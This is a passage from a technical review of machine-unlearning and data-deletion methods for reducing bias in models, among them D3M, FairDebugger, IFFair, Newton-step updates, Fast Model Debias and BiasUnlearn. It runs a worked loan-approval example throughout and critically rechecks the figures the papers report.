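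Resampling draws small groups more often and large groups less often, so the dataset stays the same size. On CelebA-Age it did exactly as well as D3M, which suggests that balancing by deletion did worse there mainly because it removed so much data. D3M's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need group labels for the training set. Resampling's results also depend on how the groups are defined. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports tests in which some groupings improved worst-group accuracy and others made it worse than no treatment.

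GroupDRO, which adjusts training to reduce the loss of the worst group, performed about as well as D3M on three of the four tasks in 2024. D3M did worse against it in *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025), which used MultiNLI and a version of CelebA where the model predicts gender and the groups are defined by hair colour. D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 77.9% to 82.0% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 72.8% on MultiNLI, but GroupDRO scored 5.4 points higher than D3M on both. Zhou and colleagues list D3M among the methods that use no group labels, so they may not have given it the labelled validation set it normally relies on. Their own method keeps all the data and adds a small correction inside the network for inputs that seem to come from a disadvantaged group. Without group labels, it beat D3M by only 0.3 points on each dataset.

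Jain and colleagues also examined the photographs D3M had picked out. Those with the worst scores included "young" people with gray hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow, and many had labelling errors. Their example is platinum blond hair confused with gray, which can't have affected the age model because it wasn't trained on the hair labels. It is therefore hard to tell how many of the ages were wrong. Deleting the five worst categories entirely raised worst-group accuracy only to 68.4%, so these descriptions account for only part of what D3M found.

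D3M depends on correct labels in the validation set. If the lender used its staff's past decisions as those labels, a model that refused the 100 creditworthy southerners would count as accurate on them. The unjust refusals could then get positive scores, and D3M would keep them.

### FairDebugger and quick deletion

Trying out thousands of possible deletions requires a model that is quick to retrain. In *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning*, Surve and Pradhan (2024) built the system FairDebugger around such a model, the random forest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts a case by a series of questions, such as "Is the applicant over 45?", and then the trees vote. Trees have no smoothly adjustable parameters, so the influence functions that Gopher uses don't apply to them.

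FairDebugger uses a form of exact unlearning, based on a type of random forest designed for quick deletion. The questions near the top of each tree are random, so they seldom depend on any one record. Lower down, each branching point stores counts of the records that passed through it and several alternative cut-offs. To delete a record, the program follows the record's path through each tree, updates the counts, and rebuilds a branch only where the old question is no longer valid.

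The search for groups works much like Gopher's, and Surve and Pradhan limited it to groups with 5% to 15% of the records. On German Credit, where the forest favours older customers, the top five groups each accounted for nearly all of the demographic parity gap:

| Group deleted | Share of records | Cut in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn account and many dependants | 5.0% | 97.8% |
| Skilled employees with savings of 100 to 500 marks | 7.1% | 95.6% |
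| Instalment plan at a bank, no co-debtor | 12.0% | 93.4% |
| No checking account, and no known property | 5.3% | 91.2% |
| Tenants recorded as divorced, separated or married women | 10.0% | 89.9% |

None of these descriptions mentions age, and they have little else in common. One explanation may be that the gap was easy to change. Nearly all the accuracy changes that Surve and Pradhan report for this dataset are multiples of 0.68%, which suggests a test set of at most a couple of hundred people. In a test set that small, a ten-point gap between younger and older customers amounts to fewer than ten predictions, and many different deletions could change those. Deleting random groups of the same size for comparison would help to settle the question.

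The figures also vary with the fairness measure. On German Credit, deleting a group of records reduced the gap in predictive parity by at most 25.3%, but deleting any one of five groups eliminated the gap in equalized odds, which compares both true and false positive rates. On the Adult income data, deleting men with bachelor's degrees, 11.7% of the records, cut the demographic parity gap between the sexes by 51.9% and slightly improved accuracy. The largest reduction in the predictive parity gap on that data was 2.3%.

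Surve and Pradhan found that quick deletion agreed with retraining for groups of up to 5% of the data. They searched groups of 5% to 15%, where they mention differences of up to 25% in either direction. If the method is exact, those differences must come from chance in training, so retraining the forest a second time could also give a different figure.

### Why a closed gap does not identify its cause

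Deleting 250 southern refusals closes the lender's gap, but only 100 of the refusals were unjust, so at least 150 of the deleted decisions were correct. The lender could delete all 200 justified refusals and 50 of the unjust ones and get the same model. Deleting 333 of the North's 400 approvals instead would also nearly close the gap, by lowering the North's approval rate to 40%. The southern refusals and northern approvals share no records, yet by the counterfactual rule each set is responsible for practically the whole gap.

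The same method would work for almost any lender. A group's approval rate is its approvals divided by its approvals plus its refusals, so if the group has any approvals, removing enough refusals will raise the rate to any desired level. This works whether all the southern refusals were unjust or all were correct, so closing the gap is not evidence of either.

Surve and Pradhan report a real case of this kind from using FairDebugger on the New York police stops. Deleting all the records of women, 6.5% of the data, removed the entire racial gap in the forest's predictions. Since most of the records are of men, the records of women seem an unlikely source of the racial bias.

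They cite the 100% drop in the importance of sex to the forest as a benefit of the deletion. But deleting all the women's records leaves only men in the training data, and a tree cannot use a feature that never varies. The importance would have dropped to zero whether or not the women's records had anything to do with the bias.

The 100% is also doubtful. Surve and Pradhan report it for demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, with the same loss of accuracy each time, so all three figures presumably describe one forest. In this dataset, 38% of one racial group and 30% of the other had the favourable label. When base rates differ like this, a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if its predictions are unrelated to the true labels. In each group, the share of favourable predictions that are correct then equals the base rate, so predictive parity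 fails. At least one of the three gaps reported as zero must therefore come from rounding or from the way they calculated it.

Defenders of these methods can reply that deletion does establish a limited kind of cause. Retraining without the records changed the gap, so the gap depended on them. Someone still has to inspect the records to find out whether they are wrong. Surve and Pradhan describe a data scientist who uses the list this way, checking the groups on it for errors.

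The lender could inspect the 300 refused applications by giving them to a second loan officer with the addresses hidden, or by comparing them with northern applications that had the same income and debts. If the review finds 100 mistakes, the lender knows which records to correct and that correcting them leaves a gap of 12 points. Searching for the deletion that brings the gap closest to zero would have removed correct decisions too. Inspection is not always possible, though. The police data record only what officers chose to write down, and no later event shows whether a frisk was justified the way repayment shows whether a loan was sound.

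### Lowering a record's weight

Training can also give a record less weight instead of deleting it. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to estimate how removing each record would change the model's loss on the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. A record counts as biased if removing it would help the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged group. The main version of the method searches for the smallest total reduction in these records' weights that achieves a chosen share of the possible improvement in fairness, while limiting the drop in overall performance. The model can then be retrained with the new weights, where 1 leaves a record unchanged and 0 is equivalent to deleting it.

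In the loan model, giving every southern refusal a weight of 1/6 closes the gap, because the 300 refusals then count as 50 and the South's approval rate becomes 200/250, or 80%. Deleting 250 refusals gives the same rate, and weighting is no better at distinguishing fair refusals from unfair ones. Unlike deletion, though, weighting keeps every applicant in the data. This makes no difference to a model that uses only the postcode, but for a model with more features, deletion might remove all the examples of, say, self-employed southerners.

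Yang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. With logistic regression, it cut the demographic parity gap by 53.8% on average. With a small neural network, the average cut was about 30%, calculated from their figures, and the results varied by dataset. The gap fell from 13.5 points to 4.0 on German Credit, but only from 19.3 to 17.3 on Adult. Accuracy rose by three points on German Credit and hardly changed on Adult.

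They also tried an older and simpler method, which gives more weight to records with a rare combination of group and label. On the COMPAS data it left a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 8.4 for IFFair, but its accuracy was lower, at 59.2% compared with 61.7%. On Adult it slightly widened the gap.

### When people delete their own data

Deleting records for privacy can also change a model's fairness, depending on whose records are deleted. If 100 southerners picked at random ask the lender to delete their records, the South's approval rate stays at about 40% and the gap at about 24 points. If all 100 are applicants the lender refused, the gap falls to 18 points. If all 100 are applicants it approved, the South's rate drops to 25% and the gap grows to 33 points.

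Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, ran the first study of such side effects, using the Adult and COMPAS data and records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns. Randomly deleting 1% to 20% of the training data had no clear effect on fairness. They then deleted half of one group, such as half of the men, and found that plain retraining changed fairness only weakly. The loan example suggests a reason. If the deleted half is a random sample, the share of favourable labels among the remaining men stays about the same. Real deletion requests may be less random.

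Zhang and colleagues tried a version of SISA, the method that trains separate models on shards of the data. This version puts the people most likely to request deletion into the same shards, so that fewer models need retraining. After the deletions, it had the most equal ratio of favourable decisions in nine of ten comparisons. This is encouraging, because other researchers have found SISA risky for minorities, but the developer has to know in advance which group will request deletion.

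Oesterling and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which a model serves one group badly, members of that group lose trust and delete their data, and the model gets worse for those who remain, giving them a reason to leave too. To test severe cases, they deleted records only from a racial minority. That minority made up about 10% of the Adult data, so their largest deletion, 10% of the whole dataset, removed nearly all of the group's records. Fairness then varied widely from one run to the next in the models trained with a penalty for unequal error rates, because the penalty compares the two groups and little data remained for one of them.

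Removing one group can also affect the accuracy of predictions for others. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) removed the demographic group that its image classifiers recognised best, with an accuracy of at least 97%. Accuracy on one of the remaining groups then shifted by as much as 71 points. The study edited the trained models or their image representations without retraining, so the editing itself may have caused some of the shift.

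## Removing their influence without training again

Retraining the loan model is quick because it has only two parameters, but retraining a large network can take days. The influence formula that helped find suspect records also estimates how far the parameters would move if the lender deleted those records and retrained the model. The Newton update moves the parameters by that amount without retraining.

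### The Newton update

The update adds up the shifts that the influence formula predicts for the examples in a forget set F:

θ_new = θ* + (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ*), summing over the examples z in F

As before, θ* stands for the trained parameters and H for the curvature of the average loss. The factor 1/n is needed because H is an average over all n examples, while the slopes are summed.

For 100 southern refusals, the slopes add up to 40 and the step is 40/500 = 0.08. This raises South's approval rate to 0.48, as in the earlier estimate, short of the 0.50 that retraining gives. The update falls short because it divides by the curvature from all 500 records, when only 400 remain. If we recompute the curvature from those 400, the step is 40/400 = 0.10 and the rate reaches exactly 0.50.

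Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proposed the recomputed version for deleting records from trained models. It is exact for a squared loss, whose curvature stays the same wherever the parameters are. The curvature of logistic regression changes as the parameters move, so a single step only comes close. To see how close, we can write South's approval rate as log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which is the scale logistic regression uses. Each refusal then has a slope of 0.4 and each record a curvature of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The approval rates after one step are:

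| Refusals removed | Retraining | Squared loss, fixed curvature | Squared loss, recomputed | Logistic loss, fixed curvature | Logistic loss, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.482 | 0.503 |
| 250 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.605 | 0.779 |

The recomputed step also came close to retraining on most of the real datasets that Koh and colleagues tested, with larger errors on one about hospital readmissions. Searching through thousands of candidate groups this way would take much more computation, because each group would need a new curvature matrix, whereas the fixed version uses the same matrix for all of them. But once the lender has settled on a forget set, it needs to recompute the curvature only once.

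In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) proved that, for logistic regression on idealised data, recomputing is much more accurate than the fixed version when the model has far more parameters than there are deleted examples. Their *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) offers a correction that needs less computation than recomputing. It divides each example's influence by 1 − h, where h measures how much of the curvature in that example's own direction comes from the example itself. When they removed up to 5% of the training data from logistic regressions on image, text and audio features, the fixed version usually underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version stayed close to the results of retraining.

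Rescaling hardly helps the lender because each southern record supplies only 1/500 of the curvature, so the corrected estimate for 100 refusals is 0.4802 instead of 0.48. The correction accounts for the curvature lost by removing each record alone, but not for the curvature lost by removing 100 similar records together. It works best in models with about as many parameters as examples, or more, where different examples mostly affect different parameters.

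A company that no longer has all the remaining data can estimate its curvature from a random sample and scale the result up, as Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) do in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*. In the South example, 40 of the 400 remaining records have a total curvature of 40, and multiplying by ten gives the correct 400. For squared loss and the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the method doesn't need the outcomes of the sampled records, so the lender could use 40 old application forms without knowing what the staff had decided. Xie and colleagues report results close to those of retraining on both simulated and real data.

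A small error matters less for bias than for privacy. Guo and colleagues point out that a small value in a parameter that should be zero can reveal that a record was in the training data, so they add random noise during training to hide such traces. The lender doesn't need that protection to treat its applicants fairly. An approval rate of 0.503 instead of 0.50 makes almost no difference to the gap.

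### How Fast Model Debias works

Fast Model Debias (Chen et al., 2023) is an early method for using such updates to reduce bias. It detects a bias, ranks the training examples that contribute to it, and then updates the model's parameters.

The method detects bias by comparing predictions on counterfactual pairs, which are examples that differ only in the protected attribute. For income records, Chen and colleagues switched the recorded sex or race. For coloured digits, they changed the colour in the image. They couldn't do this with photographs of faces, so they paired each one with a photograph of someone of the other gender who had the same label and as many other attributes in common as possible. These face pairs are approximate, because two people differ in more than gender.

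The ranking stage uses influence functions to estimate how removing each training example would change the average difference within the pairs. An example is "harmful" if removing it would reduce the bias. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a logistic regression that tells the digits 3 and 8 apart. Colour matched the digit in 95% of the training images but did not help identify the digit in the test set. The model's accuracy was only 65.17%. The most harmful images had matching colours, and the most helpful ones were among the 5% that did not match. The harmful images were correctly labelled, but they made colour look more informative than it was.

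The final stage has three versions:

1. Delete the harmful examples, by adding H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(z) to the parameters.
2. Swap each harmful example z for its counterfactual z̄, by adding H⁻¹ Σ [∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z̄)].
3. Make the same swap with pairs from a small outside dataset, which requires no access to the training data.

Chen and colleagues print these formulas without the factor 1/n, although they define H as an average. Deleting a single refusal with the first formula as printed would raise South's approval rate from 0.40 to 0.80, when the correct result is 0.4008. Their code presumably scales the step, since updates this large would be unlikely to produce their results. They also calculate the curvature once and keep it fixed, although they cite Guo and colleagues for the update.

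The outside examples in the third version were never in the training data, so the model has nothing to forget about them. Nor is there a retrained model that the result should match. The update moves the parameters roughly as if someone had added the counterfactual examples to the training data and given the originals negative weight. That can reduce a bias, but it stretches the definition of unlearning. Its advantage is speed:

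| Version | Accuracy | Counterfactual bias | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.17% | 0.3735 | |
| Delete harmful examples | 90.68% | 0.1182 | 36.87 s |
| Swap harmful examples | 91.18% | 0.1023 | 39.63 s |
| Swap outside pairs | 90.42% | 0.1051 | 0.059 s |

Chen and colleagues describe these as results for coloured digits with 99% matching colours. But the starting accuracy is the one from the test with 3s and 8s, not the 51.34% they report for all ten digits at that level of bias.

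None of the three versions would change the invented lender's model. It has no input for group, so both members of a pair get the same prediction, their slopes cancel, and the 24-point gap remains.

### Results on digits, faces and incomes

The main digit test, Colored MNIST, gives each of the ten digits its own colour in most of the training images. Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network on it and then applied the version of their method that uses outside pairs. They compared this version with methods that retrain the whole network, of which Rebias was generally the strongest. Each table cell gives accuracy, then counterfactual bias.

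| Images with the matching colour | Untreated | Fast Model Debias | Rebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 38.59%, 0.5863 | 71.70%, 0.3027 (59 s) | 71.24%, 0.3428 (1,799 s) |
| 99% | 51.34%, 0.4931 | 80.04%, 0.2042 (48 s) | 80.41%, 0.2302 (1,658 s) |
| 95% | 77.63%, 0.2589 | 89.26%, 0.1189 (56 s) | 89.63%, 0.1205 (1,714 s) |

The update matched Rebias's accuracy in about a thirtieth of the time. Much bias remained in the hardest case, where changing only the colour still shifted the prediction by 0.30 on average.

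The face experiments used a network that classifies people in CelebA photographs as blond or not blond. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.36% to 87.15% in 191 seconds, while average accuracy fell only from 94.90% to 93.41%. Counterfactual bias fell from 0.4211 to 0.0717. When the network instead predicted whether people had been labelled "attractive", worst-group accuracy rose from 40.59% to 68.16%.

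In their comparison, GroupDRO, the training method that focuses on the worst group, took eight hours and reached 84.36% for blond hair. That may be a weak version of GroupDRO. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) quotes 88.9% for it on CelebA with a larger network, and Jain and colleagues measured 90.6%. Fast Model Debias therefore seems to be about as accurate as full retraining, or slightly less so, but it is clearly faster.

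On the Adult income data, the update cut counterfactual bias for gender from 0.0195 to 0.0005 in 2.49 seconds. The bias was already low, since switching a person's recorded sex had changed the prediction by about two percentage points on average. Accuracy fell from 85.40% to 81.89%. A model that always predicts a low income would be right about 76% of the time, because that is the share of people in Adult who earn $50,000 or less. The update therefore removed more than a third of the network's advantage over that trivial model. Four of the other seven methods kept more accuracy, including SenSeI, which scored 83.91% with a bias of 0.0016. For race, the update cut bias from 0.0089 to 0.0013 with a smaller drop in accuracy, from 84.57% to 83.80%.

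### A low counterfactual bias beside a large gap

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with post-processing, which changes a model's decisions without changing the model. They used logistic regression on the Adult data. After the update, counterfactual bias for gender was 0.0019, but the demographic parity gap was still 0.1438. For race, the figures were 0.0006 and 0.4219. The gaps were smaller than those of the three post-processing methods. However, the comparison includes no untreated model, so it doesn't show how much of the original gap the update removed.

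The loan model shows the same contrast, with no counterfactual bias but a 24-point gap. In the Adult data, features such as marital status have the same role as the postcode, and the model can still use them to predict high incomes for men more often. The update nearly eliminated the effect of the sex entry, which was the only effect it targeted.

With coloured digits, the same kind of update reduced counterfactual bias from 0.3735 to 0.1051 and the demographic parity gap from 0.5895 to 0.1498. The colour groups in the test set differed only in colour, so once the model relied less on colour, little else could produce a gap. Success on this easy test is therefore weak evidence that the update would reduce bias in predictions about incomes or loans.

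The size of the Adult gap is less certain than its existence. For one post-processing method, Chen and colleagues report a gap of 0.5991 between men and women and an accuracy of 82.71%. If the gap were a plain difference in how often the model predicts high incomes, it would have to predict them for at least 60% of one group. Only about 30% of men and 11% of women in the data had high incomes, so accuracy would be below 80%, which is lower than reported. The figures may be on another scale, such as one minus the ratio of the two rates. On that scale, 0.1438 would mean that one group's rate was 86% of the other's.

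### Changing only the last layer

In the main tests on deep networks, Chen and colleagues froze every layer except the last. This makes the Newton update more reliable, because the last layer then amounts to a logistic regression on fixed features, and its loss has the bowl shape that the update assumes.

Their test of editing more layers fits this explanation. On coloured digits, changing one layer raised accuracy from 51.34% to 71.19% in under four seconds. Changing two layers raised it slightly more, to 74.18%, but left more bias and took over seven minutes. Changing three layers raised it to only 61.45%.

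The success of last-layer edits also suggests that the bias was in the last layer. If changing that layer is enough to recognise blond hair on men, the earlier layers must already have detected the hair, and the last layer was giving too much weight to signs of gender. This fits the results in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, where a method that refits only the last layer, using group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% on CelebA, against 88.9% for GroupDRO, which trains the whole network. But the earlier layers still detect gender exactly as before, so a new last layer could learn to use it again.

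Chen and colleagues did not compare any of their updated models with one retrained without the harmful examples. Their results show that the updates reduced bias, but not that they had the same effect as deleting those examples.

### Gradient ascent, LoRA and distillation

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) compares retraining with a variant of Fast Model Debias and three methods that need no curvature matrix.

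Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Training lowers the loss in small steps, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. To protect the rest of the model's abilities, Aylapuram and colleagues also lower the loss on the retained data:

θ ← θ + η ∇[L(forget set) − L(retained data)]

where η is the step size. The South example shows the danger. If both losses are averages and the forget set is 100 refusals, the slope of the expression in brackets is 0.5 at every approval rate. With η = 0.01, each step adds 0.005. The rate reaches the correct 0.50 after 20 steps and 1.00 after 120, and the formula contains no reason to stop at either. Xie and colleagues likewise warn that gradient ascent comes with no guarantee of settling down and can damage the model.

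LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB, where A is tall and narrow and B is short and wide. With a 512 by 512 matrix W, eight columns in A and eight rows in B, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144. As before, training raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retained data. Because W is unchanged, anyone who removes AB gets the biased model back.

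SCRUB is a form of teacher-student distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. In SCRUB, the student starts as a copy of the biased model and learns to agree with the teacher on retained examples and disagree with it on the forget set. For the bird and patch tests below, Aylapuram and colleagues used a model retrained without the forget set as the teacher. This undermines the purpose of the method, since anyone who has the retrained model could use it instead. It also pushes the student away from the correct outputs on the forget set, because unlearning should match the retrained model there too.

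They ran three tests, each with a medium-sized image network:

- CUB-200 contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Some species appear mostly at a distance, so the size of the bird gives away the species. The forget set was the most distant third of the photographs.
- CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes. The researchers put a red patch on half of the training pictures of birds, and those pictures were the forget set.
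- The CelebA test asks whether a person is smiling. The training data has about 60,000 smiling women and 10,000 smiling men.

For each test, the table gives the percentage by which the demographic parity gap shrank, followed by the accuracy on test images. A minus sign means the gap grew.

| Method | Birds | Red patch | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | accuracy 78.69% | accuracy 85.50% | accuracy 94.20% |
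| Retraining | 94.51%, accuracy 63.03% | 83.28%, accuracy 75.70% | −29.62%, accuracy 92.33% |
| Gradient ascent | 93.75%, accuracy 64.41% | −9.46%, accuracy 78.30% | 97.37%, accuracy 50.90% |
| LoRA | 88.53%, accuracy 57.47% | 30.28%, accuracy 79.00% | −11.84%, accuracy 88.25% |
| Distillation | 91.92%, accuracy 45.72% | 22.08%, accuracy 84.70% | 57.6%, accuracy 91.01% |
| Fast Model Debias | 94.86%, accuracy 65.13% | −34.7%, accuracy 80.40% | not tested |

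The 94.86% for birds, which Aylapuram and colleagues highlight in the paper's summary, is the relative drop in the parity gap between close, middle and distant photographs, not between groups of people. They don't report how large the gap was originally. Accuracy fell by 13.6 points, although they describe the loss as minimal in the summary. Equalized odds, which compares error rates, improved by only 46.61%.

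The parity figure is a poor guide to how well the models recognise distant birds. The untreated model recognised 80.67% of them, the retrained model 17.67%, and the model after Fast Model Debias 66.83%. The last two models score almost the same on parity, despite this large difference on the photographs they were supposed to forget. The retrained model also counts as fairer than the original, although it misses more than four in five distant birds.

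The 97.37% for smiling is easier to explain. The model's accuracy of 50.90% on a yes-or-no question is about the same as random guessing, which treats men and women equally. Aylapuram and colleagues acknowledge that the model forgot too much, yet gradient ascent ranks first on this test in their combined score for fairness, accuracy, forgetting, privacy and speed. In that score, accuracy and fairness have a quarter of the weight of the other three.

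Retraining widened the gap for smiling by almost 30%. If deleting the forget set really has that effect, a perfect unlearning method would have widened the gap too, and gradient ascent closed it only because it did not reproduce the effect of retraining. So these results can't all count as successes of unlearning.

The red patch should have been the easiest bias to remove, because the researchers had created it and knew every affected picture. LoRA did best among the faster methods but achieved little more than a third of the improvement from retraining. Fast Model Debias made the gap worse. Aylapuram and colleagues suggest that the model learned a new shortcut from the altered pictures, treating the absence of a patch as a clue. The benchmark also has problems. Retraining lowered accuracy by 9.8 points, about what a ten-class model would lose if it could no longer recognise birds, even though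 half of the bird pictures had no patch and should have remained in the training data.

### Comparisons with retraining in 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the Newton update to a much larger model in *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining*. They had further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to recommend films using 65,536 examples of people's viewing histories. The method chooses a forget set by weighing each example's estimated influence on bias against its value for accuracy. The update includes the factor 1/n and changes only the last layer of the LoRA weights from that further training.

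In one test, they tried to reduce both the preference for popular films and the difference between male and female users. The process took 1.55 hours, while training the recommender took 34.79. Li and colleagues then retrained the model without the forget set and called the remaining difference negligible. It is small, but so was the improvement:

| Measure | Before | After the update | Change | Difference from retraining |
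|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap, top 5 films | 0.6361 | 0.6339 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Demographic parity gap, top 20 films | 0.5877 | 0.5726 | 0.0151 | 0.0181 |
| Hit rate, top 5 films | 0.0220 | 0.0230 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 |

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the list contains the film the user watched next. Li and colleagues don't say in which direction the retrained model differs. For the top five films, its parity gap could be 0.6317, which is twice the improvement, or 0.6361, which is no improvement. The experiment shows that the update saves more than 30 hours, but it can't show that the update reproduces the effect of retraining on bias. Showing that would require a case where retraining changes the bias by much more than the estimate's error.

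In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference between gradient ascent and retraining. They tried to make image models forget an entire class, using datasets such as Waterbirds, where nearly every picture in that class had a background typical of the class. A model retrained without the class never predicts it, so its accuracy on the forgotten pictures is zero. After gradient ascent, accuracy on them was still 34.96% for Waterbirds and 58.59% for BAR, a set of pictures of human actions.

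Gradient ascent had mostly removed the background shortcut instead of the class. Accuracy rose on pictures from the forgotten class that had an unusual background, whereas forgetting the class would have lowered it. Kwon and colleagues confirmed this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the background from the model's internal representations. The probe became much less accurate after unlearning.

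Gradient ascent weakened a shortcut that nobody was trying to remove. That seems useful for reducing bias, but it also means that the choice of forget set doesn't determine what the model forgets. In the red-patch test of Aylapuram and colleagues, every picture in the forget set contained the shortcut, and gradient ascent widened the gap.

CUPID, a method proposed by Kwon and colleagues, is designed to control this. It measures how sharply the loss on each picture rises when the parameters shift slightly. The loss tends to rise less sharply for pictures that fit the shortcut than for the exceptions. CUPID uses this difference to separate the parameters that rely on the shortcut from those that recognise the class itself, and updates the two sets differently. On Waterbirds, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 6.91%, much closer to the zero that retraining achieves.

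## Removing stereotypes from inside a language model

Deleting records, exactly or approximately, requires a list of the records to delete, and nobody can write a short list for a stereotype in a language model. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", of which 9,000 continue with "she" and 1,000 with "he". A model that matches these frequencies gives "she" a probability of 90%. Deleting 100 of the "she" sentences lowers this only to 8,900/9,900, or 89.9%. Making the two pronouns equally likely would take 8,000 deletions, and the deleted sentences may all be true, since most nurses are women. Even that might not be enough, because the model can pick up the same association from sentences about hospitals, uniforms or night shifts.

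The goal also differs from forgetting a fact. A model that has forgotten a phone number should never produce it, but a model that never wrote "she" after "nurse" would just have a different bias. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, therefore aim for equal probabilities. If two contexts x₁ and x₂ differ only in the group they mention, any neutral word w should be equally likely after both:

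P(w | x₁) = P(w | x₂)

For example, "ambitious" should be as likely after "The girl is" as after "The boy is". Like demographic parity, this is a condition on the model's output, so again there is no retrained model for comparison.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, add the reverse condition. Given a prompt such as "The doctor is likely a", the model should assign "man" and "woman" equal probability. The two conditions can conflict. Suppose 70% of the people in a text are men, and equal shares of the men and women are doctors. The first condition then holds, but 70% of the doctors are men, so a model that matches the text will still assign "man" a higher probability.

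### How BiasUnlearn trains against stereotypes

Liu and colleagues developed BiasUnlearn, which trains a model on StereoSet, a collection of test items about gender, profession, race and religion. One item, "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", offers "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50, although a model can reach it while strongly preferring the stereotype on some items and the anti-stereotype on others. The language score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, so random guessing would give about 50.

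Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 0.4 L_forget + 0.4 L_retain + 0.2 L_KL

The forgetting loss applies to stereotyped sentences. Let r be the probability that the new model gives a sentence, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Then

L_forget = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant. The loss falls as r falls, so training makes stereotyped sentences less likely. Its slope with respect to log r is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, that is 1 at the start, 0.67 once the sentence is half as likely as before, and 0.18 once it is a tenth as likely. Gradient ascent, which simply raises the loss on the forget set, would keep pushing with a slope of 1 throughout. Liu and colleagues chose this loss, called negative preference optimization, because it is more stable.

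The retention loss is the ordinary training loss on anti-stereotyped sentences. The name is a little misleading because the model mostly preferred the stereotypes beforehand. The loss therefore teaches new associations as well as preserving old ones. This makes BiasUnlearn "unlearning" only in a loose sense, like the version of Fast Model Debias that learns from outside examples.

The divergence loss keeps the model's behaviour on unrelated sentences close to the original model's. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is Σ P log(P/Q) and equals zero only when they match. Liu and colleagues want the new model to keep every continuation that was likely under the original, which requires averaging over the original model's predictions, but their formula as printed averages over the new model's.

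Forgetting stereotypes and learning anti-stereotypes both move the model away from stereotypes, so it can end up with the opposite bias. BiasUnlearn has two guards against this. First, the forget set includes a few anti-stereotyped sentences, which oppose the effect of the rest. Second, if the stereotype score for one type of bias drops below 50 during training, the program swaps the forget and retain sets for that type. This score is based on only 50 development examples per type, so a model with no preference could easily score 43 or 57 by chance, and some swaps will be responses to noise.

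Liu and colleagues trained four models this way, using LoRA, and tested them on StereoSet items that they had kept out of training:

| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Language score before | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 62.74 | 50.83 | 92.21 | −0.20 |
| GPT2-large | 64.26 | 50.62 | 92.49 | −0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.19 | 49.92 | 92.26 | −1.42 |
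| Llama3-8B | 67.69 | 51.71 | 94.08 | −0.40 |

A simpler method, which only trains the model on anti-stereotyped sentences, lowered Llama3-8B's overall score to 55.18 but left its gender score at 69.05, compared with 54.69 for BiasUnlearn. BiasEdit, which alters selected parameters, overshot to 45.20 on Llama3-8B and lowered its language score by 26 points.

Liu and colleagues measured what each part of BiasUnlearn contributes by removing the parts one at a time and training GPT2-large for 1,000 steps. Removing the retention loss lowered the language score from 92.95 to 57.72, not far above guessing. Removing either of the other two parts damaged language less but reversed the bias. The stereotype score fell from 53.73 with the complete method to 43.14 without the divergence loss and 44.72 without the anti-stereotyped sentences in the forget set. So the divergence loss helps prevent a reversal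 at least as much as the anti-stereotyped sentences, which were designed for that purpose.

These tests use the same kind of item as the training data. On CrowS-Pairs, a separate collection of sentence pairs, Llama3-8B's score for gender fell from 60.31 to 49.62 and its score for religion from 74.29 to 52.38. However, Liu and colleagues took the CrowS-Pairs models from a different point in training than the StereoSet models, so their results don't show that any one model scores close to 50 on both.

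They also had GPT-4 judge text written by an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, a version trained further to follow requests. The share of biased continuations fell from 50% to 25% for gender and from 52% to 30% for religion. In conversations, the share for gender fell only from 22% to 21%. The method reduced bias in most cases, but much less completely than a stereotype score near 50 suggests.

### Copying the changes into another model

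Because LoRA keeps its additions separate from the original weights, Liu and colleagues could train them on a base model and then add them to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. This worked nearly as well as training the instruction-tuned model directly:

| Stereotype score | Untreated | Trained directly | Changes copied from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | 66.04 | 48.42 | 50.75 |
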